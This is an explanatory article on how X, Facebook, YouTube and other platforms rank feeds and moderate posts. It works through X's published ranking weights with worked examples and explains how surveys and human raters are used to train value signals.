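# How social media platforms tune ranking and moderation toward stated values

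## How a feed and its moderation are built, and where values enter

Social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) show each user a feed, a list of posts or videos that software assembles each time the user opens the app. Far more posts are available than anyone could read, so platforms use a ranker, the model and formula that put candidate posts in order for each user. Platforms also use content moderation, which consists of the rules, software and staff that deal with forbidden or unwelcome posts.

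A platform's stated values are what the company publicly says its feed and moderation are for. The feed may be meant to bring friends closer, inform people, or leave them glad of the time they spent, while moderation is meant to keep out threats, spam and the sexual exploitation of children. A computer cannot directly measure whether a post is "meaningful" or "harmful", so engineers have to substitute something countable for each word. They do this at several points between when a post is published and when it appears on someone's screen.

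### From publication to the screen

X is the easiest platform to trace because it publishes code for its main feed, For You. X (2026) described the feed's sequence of steps with the May release, and JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent walk-through of the August release, adds many details.

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a flooded street. X's servers add it to a store of recent posts. When another user opens the app, the system loads that reader's data, mainly the accounts they follow and their recent likes, replies and shares, and gathers a few thousand candidate posts. If the reader follows the person who posted the photograph, it can come straight from the store. Otherwise, it must come through retrieval, a search for strangers' posts that suit the reader's past behaviour. One neural network turns the reader's history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for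 each post. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the posts with the highest totals become candidates. The system never scores a stranger's post that misses this cut for that reader, so later steps can't add it to their feed.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, the reader's own posts, posts they have already seen, and anything from an author they have blocked or with a word they have muted. Most of these filters do routine cleanup or apply the reader's own choices.

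The prediction step follows. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, estimates how likely this particular reader is to like the photograph, reply to it, repost it, open the photographer's profile, block the photographer, report the post and so on. The August version makes about sixty such predictions, including how many seconds the reader will look. Measured actions of this sort (likes, replies, shares, clicks, time spent) go by the name of engagement. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the products:

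score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

X gives positive weights to actions it wants more of and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. X says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, but that claim is about the model's inputs. People still enter the weights, which X now publishes, in a configuration file.

The model scores each post independently, so ten posts about flooded streets could appear in a row. To add variety, the system then lowers the score of each additional post by the same author, lowers the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow, and reorders the list to separate near-identical posts. It keeps 50 posts to show the reader about 35, because a final safety check, which can pass a post, cover it with a warning or drop it, will remove some. Advertisements are added last, and placing them can change the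 order of the ordinary posts again.

Facebook's sequence is similar, according to *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that its parent company, Meta, updated in June 2026. The system first gathers posts from friends, groups and pages, leaving out those already flagged for breaking the rules. A lightweight model picks roughly 500, heavier models make predictions about them, and the system ranks them by a relevance score while keeping a mix of formats. YouTube, which has no network of friends to draw on, compares a viewer's habits with those of similar viewers and suggests what those viewers watched.

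### The path of a rule

Moderation starts with a written policy. X's *Our approach to policy development and enforcement philosophy* describes staff who study online behavior, draft the policy's public wording, write guidance for reviewers that has to work across millions of posts, train the review teams and then begin enforcement. The public wording may be only a few sentences long, so reviewers also need the guidance, which explains what those sentences mean in awkward cases.

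Next, the platform has to find the posts that break the rule. Users report some, and software flags others. X said in its annual safety report to Singapore's media regulator that it combines machine learning with human review. The software is usually a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a post belongs to a category such as hate speech. The platform acts when the estimate passes a chosen threshold. Reports and software both lack context. Insults between friends can look like abuse to a stranger, so X sometimes waits for a report from the person targeted before acting.

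When X decides what to do about a post, it considers whether the post targets a person or group, the author's record, how severe the violation is, and whether the public has a legitimate interest in seeing the post. X may order the author to delete the post, limit the account temporarily, or suspend it permanently. It may also leave a rule-breaking post up if a team drawn from several departments judges it newsworthy.

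Demotion means showing a post to fewer people without taking it down. The demotion measures in X's *California Terms of Service Report* range from placing a post lower among the replies to excluding it from search and both main timelines, so that people find it only on the author's own profile. For most authors, that last measure probably has nearly the same effect as removal.

An author who disagrees with a moderation decision may be able to appeal, but only if they know about it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in 2023 for the Knight First Amendment Institute that platforms increasingly demote borderline posts silently, and called this a major transparency problem. That same year, Twitter (now X) promised to put visible labels on posts whose reach it had restricted. At first, the labels covered only hateful conduct. Authors could send feedback on a label, but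 the company did not guarantee that it would reply or restore the post's reach, and said it was still working on appeals.

Moderation feeds back into the ranking system through the safety check at the end. JOPR found that X's code applies 26 more checks to posts from authors the reader does not follow. Some of these rely on classifiers that engineers have tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even if they also catch innocent posts. The photographer's post of the flooded street might therefore reach followers but no one else, without anyone having ruled on it.

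### Where somebody chooses

Values enter a feed through its written policy and, less obviously, through the choice of what to measure. Changing the measurements can change which posts the ranker favours, even if the posts themselves stay the same. When Twitter released its formula in 2023, Narayanan noticed that it did not include a prediction of how long a user would pause over a post. He approved, arguing that optimising for involuntary attention amplifies things that people cannot help staring at but would never choose to share. The 2026 formula does count viewing time. In October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), X's owner announced models that better predict viewing time and whether people read a post to the end.

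Setting a feed's ranking weights also involves a value judgment. Someone has to decide how much a likely reply should count relative to a likely like, and data alone can't settle this because the answer depends on what the feed is for. In moderation, a lower threshold for acting on posts catches more violations but also affects more innocent posts. A company can't avoid taking a position, because any threshold it picks favours one error over the other.

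Then there is the test that a change has to pass before launch, usually an A/B test. Engineers divide users at random into two groups. Group A keeps the current ranker and group B gets the altered one. After some days or weeks the engineers compare an agreed metric, say minutes per user per day:

estimated effect = average in group B − average in group A

Users are assigned to the two groups at random, so a big news story or a holiday affects both about equally, and a gap larger than chance would normally produce can be attributed to the change being tested. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so a test with millions of users can detect a shift of a fraction of a percent.

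The statistics are sound, but they don't show whether the metric was worth raising. *On YouTube's recommendation system* reports that views immediately fell by 20 percent when YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012. YouTube kept the change because it thought time spent watching reflected value better than clicks did. A rule against launches that reduce views would have blocked it, so whoever picks the launch metric can in effect block changes that serve any value the metric leaves out.

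A/B tests also miss some of a change's effects. Authors adapt to what gets rewarded, and readers in both groups see what those authors write, so part of the effect reaches group A too and drops out of the comparison. Slow effects may appear only after the test has ended. A company can still learn far more from these tests than outsiders can from its code. Narayanan gave the example of Twitter multiplying paying subscribers' scores by two to four. He pointed out that this did not mean two to four times as many readers, and that only Twitter could know the true figure, if it had run the test. X's *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited* says that the company is "constantly running experiments", some of which reduce how many people see certain posts.

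### What platforms say they want, and what they can count

A proxy is a measurable signal that stands in for a value nobody can measure directly. The platforms' own statements show how soon a proxy becomes necessary.

*Building a Better News Feed for You* (Facebook, 2016) listed friends and family as the feed's first priority and informing people as the next. In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", as Fortune (2018) reported. Only the people in an exchange could say whether it was meaningful, and perhaps not even they could at the time. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Adam Mosseri (2018), who then ran the feed, explained that Facebook would pursue this goal by predicting which posts people would want to discuss,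 share and react to with friends, and ranking those higher. But a bitter quarrel in the comments also counts as back-and-forth discussion. Mosseri saw at least part of this problem. He added that goading people into commenting was not meaningful and that Facebook would continue to demote posts that did it.

A version of that patch still appears in X's code release of early December 2026, which contains labels for posts that push people to reply. According to X's description, a labelled post gets no credit for predicted replies. Peter Mick, who reads each release, could not confirm in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the rule is live, because one switch is missing from the public code.

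Meta currently says that Facebook shows people what they will find "most valuable and relevant". The predictions it lists include how likely a user is to scroll past a post, open it full screen, or look up who liked it. These are all behaviours, and Meta is assuming that they indicate how much people value a post.

YouTube has ranked videos by a series of proxies for viewer satisfaction, each introduced to fix a problem with the last. It first used clicks, but in 2011 it noticed that people clicked on misleading titles and then left. It switched to watch time, but people also stay up late watching videos they later wish they had skipped. So YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer the surveys, so YouTube trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone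 else would have responded, and checks it against answers held back from training. The ranking therefore relies mostly on predicted ratings, which are an indirect measure of the satisfaction YouTube set out to promote.

Besides satisfaction, YouTube values what it calls responsibility. The company notes that someone may be delighted by a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but it still does not want to recommend that video. To measure responsibility, YouTube has human evaluators judge videos against published guidelines, asking for instance whether a video is misleading or could cause harm. Classifiers trained on their judgements then assess every video on the site, and YouTube demotes those classified as borderline. This demotion can override engagement signals that favour a video.

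X's goal is to maximise "unregretted user-seconds", Elon Musk wrote in a post quoted in Raw Story's *Elon Musk announces major change to his X app*. He conceded that negativity was increasing the time people spent without increasing the time they were glad of. However, the figure X announced was total seconds, on average 360.7 billion over seven days according to Fortune (2024). Musk defended this as the hardest measure to game. That may be right, but it includes time that users regret. Regret tends to come after people close the app, so clicks don't record it. Predicting whether someone will finish reading a post comes a little closer to measuring unregretted time, though people also finish posts that infuriate them.

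X's other well-known principle, "Freedom of Speech, Not Freedom of Reach", concerns moderation. Where appropriate, the company makes a violating post harder to find instead of removing it. Twitter's announcement accurately described such posts as "potentially violating" a policy, since with millions of posts the company has to rely on a reviewer's or a classifier's judgment, which may be wrong. X also says that it does not limit posts because of anyone's views or opinions, but users can't confirm this from a feed, which doesn't show why a post was limited.

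### Steering and drift

Steering is any shift in ranking or moderation toward an aim the platform has not declared. It is deliberate if someone ordered it, as when an owner has engineers boost the owner's own posts, and drift if it came from incentives or training without an order.

X provided a clear example of drift in the summer of 2026. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, posts written to provoke anger, 404 Media reported. The formula gave points for likely replies, presumably because replies look like conversation. Angry people reply a great deal, so the model learned to predict replies to infuriating posts, and those posts rose in the ranking. Missing data can also cause drift. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* quotes Bier's announcement in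 July that the system had been missing data on which users follow each other, so friends appeared less often in people's replies and the section felt like a "battleground" with strangers.

Learned models make the two kinds of steering harder to tell apart. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that preferences once visible in X's source code are now inside the trained model. According to the comment, the model learned to treat posts that draw many reactions as interesting, and because populist and right-wing accounts draw a disproportionate share of reactions, the feed favors them without any code that specifies this. The mechanism is plausible, but confirming the lean requires measuring actual feeds. Even a measured lean would be consistent with either kind of steering, because an owner who likes the result can leave the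 training objective unchanged.

Bier's account contains a milder version of that problem. He said X was aware that angry replies were causing people to see more of the same, and that it then changed the formula to favour friends' posts. Until that change, the company was running a ranker with an effect it knew about but had never ordered. This is still drift by the definition above, but the longer a company leaves a known effect in place, the less it can excuse itself by saying it never ordered it.

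## How a ranking formula turns values into an order of posts

X's feed served so much ragebait partly because its ranking formula gave posts points for likely replies, and a person had chosen how many. Outsiders couldn't see that number until August 2026. The code X released in May contained a weighted sum, which covered 22 actions according to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, but helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* found that the release left out the numeric weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), dates their publication to 13 August. Nobody can tell from the file alone whether the live feed uses exactly these weights, but they are enough to show how the formula works and what happens when someone changes it.

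### The weights of August 2026

Written out term by term, the weighted sum for one post and one reader is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action (a like, say) and w₁ is its weight. A few terms use a predicted amount, such as seconds of viewing, instead of a probability. The main weights were:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the link | 20 |
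| Reply | 5 |
| Send by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Only the ratios between the weights affect the order of posts. If X multiplied every weight by ten, every score would also be multiplied by ten and the order would not change. A weight of 5 for replies is therefore meaningful only in relation to the other weights.

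The proportions between the weights are easy to misread. JOPR found an explanation in the code that the weights also allow for how often people take each action. Rare actions need large weights to have any effect on the total. Suppose X's engineers valued likes and copied links equally, and likes happened forty times as often. The engineers would set the weights at 0.5 for likes and 20 for copied links, the published figures, to give both actions the same average effect on the feed. Antipov's headline may therefore not reflect any preference for copied links. X has not published the two components separately, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 20 reflects the value X places on copied links and how much corrects for their rarity.

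The negative weights also don't seem to be a scale of disapproval. The weight for blocking someone is less negative than the weight for tapping "not interested", and it is hard to believe that X considers blocking milder. A correction for frequency, or something about how well the model predicts blocks, seems a likelier reason.

### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

The formula uses the model's estimates of how likely one reader, who has not yet seen the post, is to like or report it. It has no term for past likes or reports. Many users divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that a single report wipes out 468 likes. On the day of the release, Malk wrote in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "One report can destroy your entire post."

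The correct reading of the 468 is that the like and report terms cancel out when the reader is 468 times as likely to like the post as to report it. If the chance of a like is 6 percent, the like term adds 0.03 to the score. The chance of a report would have to reach 0.03 ÷ 234, or about 1 in 7,800, to cancel that. If the chance of a report is 1 in 100,000, the report term subtracts only 0.0023, about 8 percent of what the like term added.

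A campaign of false reports could still hurt an author, but more slowly. JOPR points out that coordinated reports might affect the model's training, moderation, or other systems outside the formula. If thousands of people report an account's posts, the next version of the model may predict a higher probability of reports on similar posts, even from readers who had no part in the campaign.

People made the same mistake about Twitter's 2023 weights, which were 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists these figures and equates one reply of the last kind with 150 likes.

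### Two posts and one reader

Two posts about the same flood compete for the same reader. Post A is a photograph of the flooded street, and Post B blames the mayor for the flood. The probabilities below are invented, and the weights are X's from August.

| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.0300 | 0.03 | 0.0150 |
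| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | 0.0200 | 0.02 | 0.1000 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0.001 | 0.0200 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.0005 | −0.0216 | 0.001 | −0.0432 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.0023 | 0.00005 | −0.0117 |
| **Score** | | | **0.046** | | **0.080** |

Post B scores well above the other post. The reader is half as likely to like it, twice as likely to dismiss it and five times as likely to report it, but the chance of a reply outweighs these differences.

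If the reply weight is cut from 5 to 1, with the same posts, reader and model predictions, post A's score falls to about 0.030 and post B's to about 0.0001, so the photograph goes first. The order flips when the reply weight passes roughly 2.9. The predicted probabilities can't show which side of 2.9 is right. An engineer who thinks of replies as conversation will want a higher weight, and one who thinks of them as quarrels will want a lower weight.

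The reply weight was 27 times the like weight in Twitter's 2023 formula and ten times the like weight in the August 2026 formula. The drop fits a remark in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who confirmed that X had once set the feed to favour replies but said this "is no longer true". The comparison is only suggestive, because the two formulas use different models, which may estimate replies on different scales.

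### Adjustments after the sum

X applies five adjustments to the weighted sum to get the final score, and most of them reflect a further preference about which posts should rank higher.

First, the system deals with posts whose sum is negative. skills.sh's *x algo scoring* reproduces the rule from an earlier 2026 version of the code:

if S < 0, new score = (S + N) ÷ W × c

otherwise, new score = S + c

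S is the weighted sum, N is the combined size of the negative weights, W is a total over all the weights, and c is a small constant. The rule maps every negative sum to a narrow band just above zero, which keeps those posts in order and below all the others. It also prevents later penalties from raising the worst posts' scores. These penalties multiply scores by fractions, and multiplying a negative score of −0.04 by 0.75 would raise it to −0.03.

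The next adjustment helps posts that few people have seen. In August, X could lift one such post per feed to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and the post had fewer than 1,000 impressions. The rule has no limit on account age, so a ten-year-old account with 300 followers also qualifies, although Antipov describes the adjustment as a bonus for new authors. Without such a rule, a ranker that learns from past reactions would be unlikely to show a post that has none. X had also written a version that randomly picks a plausible like rate for each unseen post and shows the post with the highest one, but it was switched off in August.

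Repeated posts by one author then lose part of their score. With k as the number of the author's posts already counted, the multiplier is

f + (1 − f) × dᵏ

JOPR's August figures are 100 percent for the first post, 62.5 for the second, 43.75 for the third and about 34 for the fourth. They match f = 0.25 and d = 0.5. The multiplier never drops below a quarter, so when someone posts all morning, their later posts rank lower in the feed but don't disappear from it.

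X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the reader doesn't follow the account that posted it. If post B comes from such an account, its score drops from 0.080 to 0.060, which still places it above the photograph. If it is also that account's second post in the batch, its score falls to about 0.038 and the photograph ranks higher. JOPR reports that X applies the same 25 percent cut to replies and reposts by followed accounts, so only their original posts avoid it. The formula thus favours accounts the reader has chosen to follow, and favours their original posts over their replies and reposts.

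Variety comes last. X uses a determinantal point process, a mathematical method for picking a set of items that are good individually and unlike one another. In the textbook version, two posts with qualities q₁ and q₂ and a similarity s between 0 and 1 are worth, as a pair,

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

Two near-copies with a similarity of 0.9 keep only 19 percent of their joint value, while two posts with a similarity of 0.3 keep 91 percent. X's version covers roughly the top 150 posts and has a setting that runs from 0, where only variety counts, to 1, where only score counts. In August it was set to 0.65. After the method selects posts, the system sorts them by score again, so variety mostly affects which posts are included and has much less effect on which comes first. Machine Learning At Scale had found this method in May in an experimental component next to the production scorer, so the method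 seems to have moved into regular use over the summer.

### What X changed between July and December

In July, just before it published the weights, X added a bonus for original posts by mutual follows (people who follow each other). The bonus raises the reply weight on those posts from 5 to 20. Bier wanted it to make replies less of a battleground and help clusters form around shared interests, according to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026).

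If a mutual follow took the flood photograph, its score rises from 0.046 to 0.106, well above the 0.060 for the stranger's attack on the mayor. But the bonus multiplies only the chance of a reply. It adds just 0.003 to the score of a post by a friend whose posts the reader enjoys but almost never answers, where the reply probability is 0.0002. X is promoting conversation between acquaintances, and the bonus does little for friends who look at each other's posts without replying.

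From August on, X updated the public code often enough for Mick to follow one weight through five values. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The successive increases were about 10, 10, 1.5 and 5 percent. Such round figures suggest that people adjusted the weight by hand and checked the results, though a program that tunes weights in fixed steps could produce the same pattern.

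It is tempting to conclude that X came to care more about what readers don't want. That depends on the comparison. Over the same months the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, while a copied link stayed at 20. Measured against a copied link, "not interested" grew from 2.2 times the size to 2.8. Measured against a like, it shrank from 86 times to 79. The weight of a click, meanwhile, fell from 0.4 to 0.274. Taken together, the changes shift influence toward taps by which people say outright that they approve or disapprove, and away from clicks, which a misleading headline can also produce. The weights for mutes, blocks and reports did not move. (The mythical 468 would by December have been about 330.)

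In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, Narayanan saw a benefit in heavy negative weights because they let people improve their feeds by spending a little time teaching the system what they didn't want. Mick writes that the predicted chance of "not interested" grows as a post strays from its topic. If so, a larger penalty gives readers more control but also pushes authors to keep to one subject, even if nobody at X intended that.

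X also widened the trial for little-seen posts. By December it covered posts by authors with up to 50,000 followers, during a post's first two hours or first 200 views. Early likes helped decide which post got the slot. In the newest release, X limited the trial to people who read the post's language. This spares readers posts they can't understand, but Mick suspects that posts with only an image or emojis may be left out, since X can't tell what language they are in.

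#### Cancelling the credit for bait

Once a platform publishes its weights, authors can see what to chase. Four days after the August release, Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) relayed Business Insider's advice on working within the system. Narayanan had raised this risk in 2023.

X's answer to one kind of gaming was its labels for reply bait, which have counterparts for posts that push people to share or click. According to Mick, X added them on 19 November, switched off at first. An automated spam check that uses Grok, X's AI model, attaches them to posts by large and small accounts alike. Since the December release, the system looks up the labels of the top 200 candidates while it builds a feed. If the rule is live, which the public code leaves open, the formula for a labelled post becomes

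score = Σ (weight × credit × predicted probability)

where credit is 0 for the action the author was fishing for and 1 for everything else. A post labelled for reply bait also gets the label for clicks.

With the December weights, and assuming an ordinary reply still has a weight of 5, the photograph scores 0.052 and the attack on the mayor scores 0.074. If the attack ends with "Agree? Tell me below!" and receives the label, it loses the 0.1 it had from likely replies. Its score drops to −0.026, which puts it in the band at the bottom with the other posts that have negative scores.

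The reply weight treats every likely reply as a good sign, but under the label, a reply's value depends on why people reply. An AI model has to judge that from the post, which will be hard in some cases. For example, someone who asks whether anyone knows a plumber who can come tonight is also pushing people to reply, but for a good reason.

The December code contains another such judgement, a penalty that X has not switched on. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70 percent if its reposts exceed 7 percent of its likes, or if its link draws an unusually large number of clicks. X calls the measure "negativity", presumably because people repost things that anger them without liking them. People also repost flood warnings and obituaries without liking them, which may be one reason X has not turned the penalty on.

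### The move toward viewing time

In October 2026, Elon Musk announced models for X that predict viewing time and whether users finish reading a post. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described them as a turn away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK was more careful, noting that X had not explained the rollout or how much weight the new predictions would carry relative to existing signals.

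The August formula already included viewing time, with a weight of 0.004 per second. If the model's output is in plain seconds, a ten-second look adds 0.04, almost as much as the photograph's entire score. JOPR warns that the way the system normalises its predictions could change this, so the calculation is only a rough guide. The August file also held a yes-or-no prediction of whether the reader would linger at all, but X gave it a weight of zero and used the measure that rises with every second instead.

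A more accurate prediction model can reorder the feed even if the weights in the configuration file stay the same. If an old model predicts that the reader will spend six seconds on each of the two flood posts, it adds 0.024 to both August scores and their order doesn't change. If a more accurate model predicts fourteen seconds on the photograph and four on the attack, it adds 0.056 to the photograph's score and 0.016 to the attack's, and the photograph now leads by 0.102 to 0.096.

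Predicting whether people will finish reading a post may be partly meant to correct for counting seconds. A long post can collect many seconds from readers who give up halfway, while a ten-word post is almost impossible not to finish, so using both measures would offset some of each one's bias toward a particular length. By early December, on Mick's reading, the formula gave a weight of 0.385 to opening a post and staying at least ten seconds. It also included a prediction of whether viewers would finish a video of more than 30 seconds, with a weight of zero. A zero weight lets engineers check how accurate a prediction is before it affects anyone's feed.

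X seems to value attention here, including the attention of people who never tap anything. This gives those people more influence over their own feeds. Narayanan's objection to optimising for involuntary attention also applies.

### Values that no weight shows

The formula multiplies each weight by a probability from Phoenix, X's trained model, and the published code is not enough to reproduce those probabilities. The anonymous guide *What's missing* notes that the August release included Phoenix's architecture but not its trained parameters or the way X assembles each user's history of actions. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, described much the same gap in 2023. An outsider can redo the multiplication for the post attacking the mayor, but can't find out why the model gave it a 2 percent chance of a reply.

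The gap matters more now that X has dropped its hand-written features, a change that PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported in January. Before that, a rule favouring posts with pictures, for example, would have been visible in the code. If the model has learned the same preference from people's past engagement, it is spread across millions of numbers that X does not publish.

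Choices about training data also act like weights. A model trained on every reply learns to predict replies of all kinds, including furious ones. If engineers excluded any reply that ended with one person blocking the other, the model would predict something closer to civil conversation, and the predicted chance of a reply to the attack on the mayor might fall from 0.02 to 0.005. The reply weight would still be 5, but the attack's total score would be about 0.005, far below the photograph's. X has not said which kinds of replies it trains on.

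The model also learns more from some users than from others. A user who replies fifty times a day supplies far more examples of replying than one who only reads, so the model's predictions about what prompts a reply are based largely on people who reply often. Phoenix does adjust its predictions to each user, based on their recent actions and a stored profile, but when it has little data about someone, it relies on patterns learned from others.

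*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined how the feed relates to the values users say they hold. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the better the model predicts people's behaviour, the further their feed drifts from those values. This fits the formula, because if people reply to posts they wish they hadn't seen, predicting replies more accurately puts more of those posts in their feeds. The study also found that X served more ragebait to people who called themselves Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear. None of the published weights refers to a party, so if the ranking formula produces that difference, it must do so through the predicted probabilities.

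The labels for bait are also partly hidden. An AI model assigns them, and X's instructions to that model determine what counts as pushing people to reply. The August release left out the prompts for the service that runs such checks.

Finally, the formula can weigh only actions that somebody thought to record and predict. Even a recorded action may have a weight of zero, as Mick finds for bookmarks, which people often use for posts they want to return to. If a reader learns from the photograph which road to avoid, then closes the app and takes another one, X records only a few seconds of viewing time.

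## How raters and surveys teach a feed what to value

A platform can ask readers whether the flood photograph was useful to them. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok run satisfaction surveys, which ask a small share of users whether a post was worth their time or matched their interests. But users can't report on every value, as YouTube's flat-Earth example showed. To judge things like accuracy, platforms use raters, people who assess posts against written instructions.

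*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), by Jonathan Stray and co-authors, illustrates the usual procedure with a news service that wants to show constructive disagreement. The service's team writes a question for raters, such as whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives. The team uses the answers as positive and negative examples to train a model that predicts the answer for unrated articles, then uses those predictions in the ranking. Surveys work the same way, with users in place of raters.

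### Writing the question

Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where people from seven platforms exchanged findings with academics. Several had found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get quite different answers. Some also found it hard to get people to pick anything but a four or a five on a five-point scale. Even a decent post can be "worth your time", so asking about that does little to separate decent posts from excellent ones. One YouTube survey addressed this by offering mostly superlatives, on a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

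The choice of question also depends on what the company hopes to predict. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared "Was this video worth your time?" with a new question that asks people how likely they are to come back to the platform for similar posts. They collected more than 60,000 answers to each question across 18 countries. Users' average answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.63 within the same type of content, so the questions overlap but are not interchangeable. The new question better predicted whether people came back the next day. That is useful to Meta, but people also return to things they are trying to give up, so a feed built on the new question could serve them worse than one built on the old question.

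### Asking a few people and correcting for the rest

Very few people answer feed surveys. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, shows its questionnaire on about 0.5 percent of video views, and fewer than 2 percent of those questionnaires get a click, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). A million views therefore produce about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers. For nearly every video a platform considers showing someone, it has no answer from that person, so it needs a model to predict one.

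The timing of a survey affects whose opinions it counts. Kuaishou waits until a viewer has watched a video for seven seconds or reached its halfway point, so that the answer reflects a real viewing. This leaves out people who swiped away at once, who presumably didn't like the video. Bakhshi and colleagues instead triggered their surveys at random, including on videos that people had skipped.

Non-response adds another bias, because people who answer surveys differ from people who don't. Suppose a platform shows 10,000 surveys, half to enthusiasts and half to casual users. The numbers are invented:

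| Group | Surveys shown | Share who answer | Answers | Share who liked the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 5,000 | 4% | 200 | 80% |
| Casual users | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 40% |

Of the 250 people who answered, 180 liked the video, which is 72 percent. If everyone had answered, the figure would have been 60 percent. The standard correction gives each answer a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ probability that this person answers

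Each enthusiast then counts 25 times and each casual user 100 times, and the estimate is 60 percent. In practice the platform has to estimate how likely each person is to answer a survey. TikTok trained a second model to do this, and one of its most important inputs was how many surveys a person had submitted before (Yu, Wen and colleagues, *USM*, 2024).

The correction works only if the casual users who answer resemble those who don't. If only the annoyed ones answer, weighting makes the estimate worse. Weighting also gives a few rare respondents a lot of influence, so Bakhshi and colleagues trimmed the extreme cases.

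Even so, surveys have two advantages over likes and replies. A small share of users typically produces most of the engagement, whereas a survey can sample from all users. Also, a group that wants to promote a post can't choose to be surveyed.

### Measuring whether raters agree

Before training a model on raters' judgments, a team needs to know whether the raters agree with one another. Suppose two of them each label the same 100 posts as harmful or not harmful:

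| | B: harmful | B: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: harmful** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **A: not harmful** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They gave the same label to 80 posts, which sounds respectable. But both say "not harmful" most of the time, so they would often match by luck. If each had handed out labels at random, in the same proportions, they would both have said "harmful" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of posts and "not harmful" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent. Chance alone would produce 68 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from chance toward perfect agreement:

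κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This one is low because, as the table shows, the raters agreed on only 10 of the 30 posts that at least one of them called harmful.

A low kappa may mean that the raters were careless or the instructions were vague. The team can rewrite the instructions, add examples and try again. But with a contested value such as "harmful", kappa may stay low because careful people disagree about what harm is. The team could always raise kappa by asking only, for instance, whether a post contains a slur from a fixed list. The raters would then agree almost perfectly, but on a much narrower question than whether the post is harmful.

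Another response is to collect more opinions. YouTube gets about nine for each video its evaluators assess, according to YouGov. If 60 percent of all possible raters would call a video harmful, a random panel of nine would produce a majority for "harmful" about 73 percent of the time, so a second panel could easily reverse the first. A panel of several hundred would almost always reach the same verdict, but the verdict alone would not show that 40 percent disagree. Training the model on the share of raters who said "harmful", instead of on the majority's label, would preserve that information.

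### From a few answers to a score for every post

A ranker learns from so many clicks and views that a handful of survey answers hardly affects it. Kuaishou gave the answers their own small set of parameters inside the model, which training on clicks and views can't overwrite.

Meta used a simpler method for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model that combines the main ranker's existing predictions with some new data and learns how they relate to viewers' answers to a five-point question about whether a video matches their interests. From these answers, the model might learn, for example, that a long predicted viewing time is a weak sign of interest when the predicted chance of a like is very low.

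The predictions are often wrong. When the Reels model marked a video as a good match, viewers agreed 63 percent of the time, up from 48 percent for Meta's earlier rules. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4 percent (0.2 squared) of the variation in answers.

The last step is to add the prediction to the ranking formula. TikTok's version is

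final score = Σ (weight × predicted survey answer) + other scores

where the other scores cover likes, follows and so on, and the weight can be negative for an answer such as "inappropriate".

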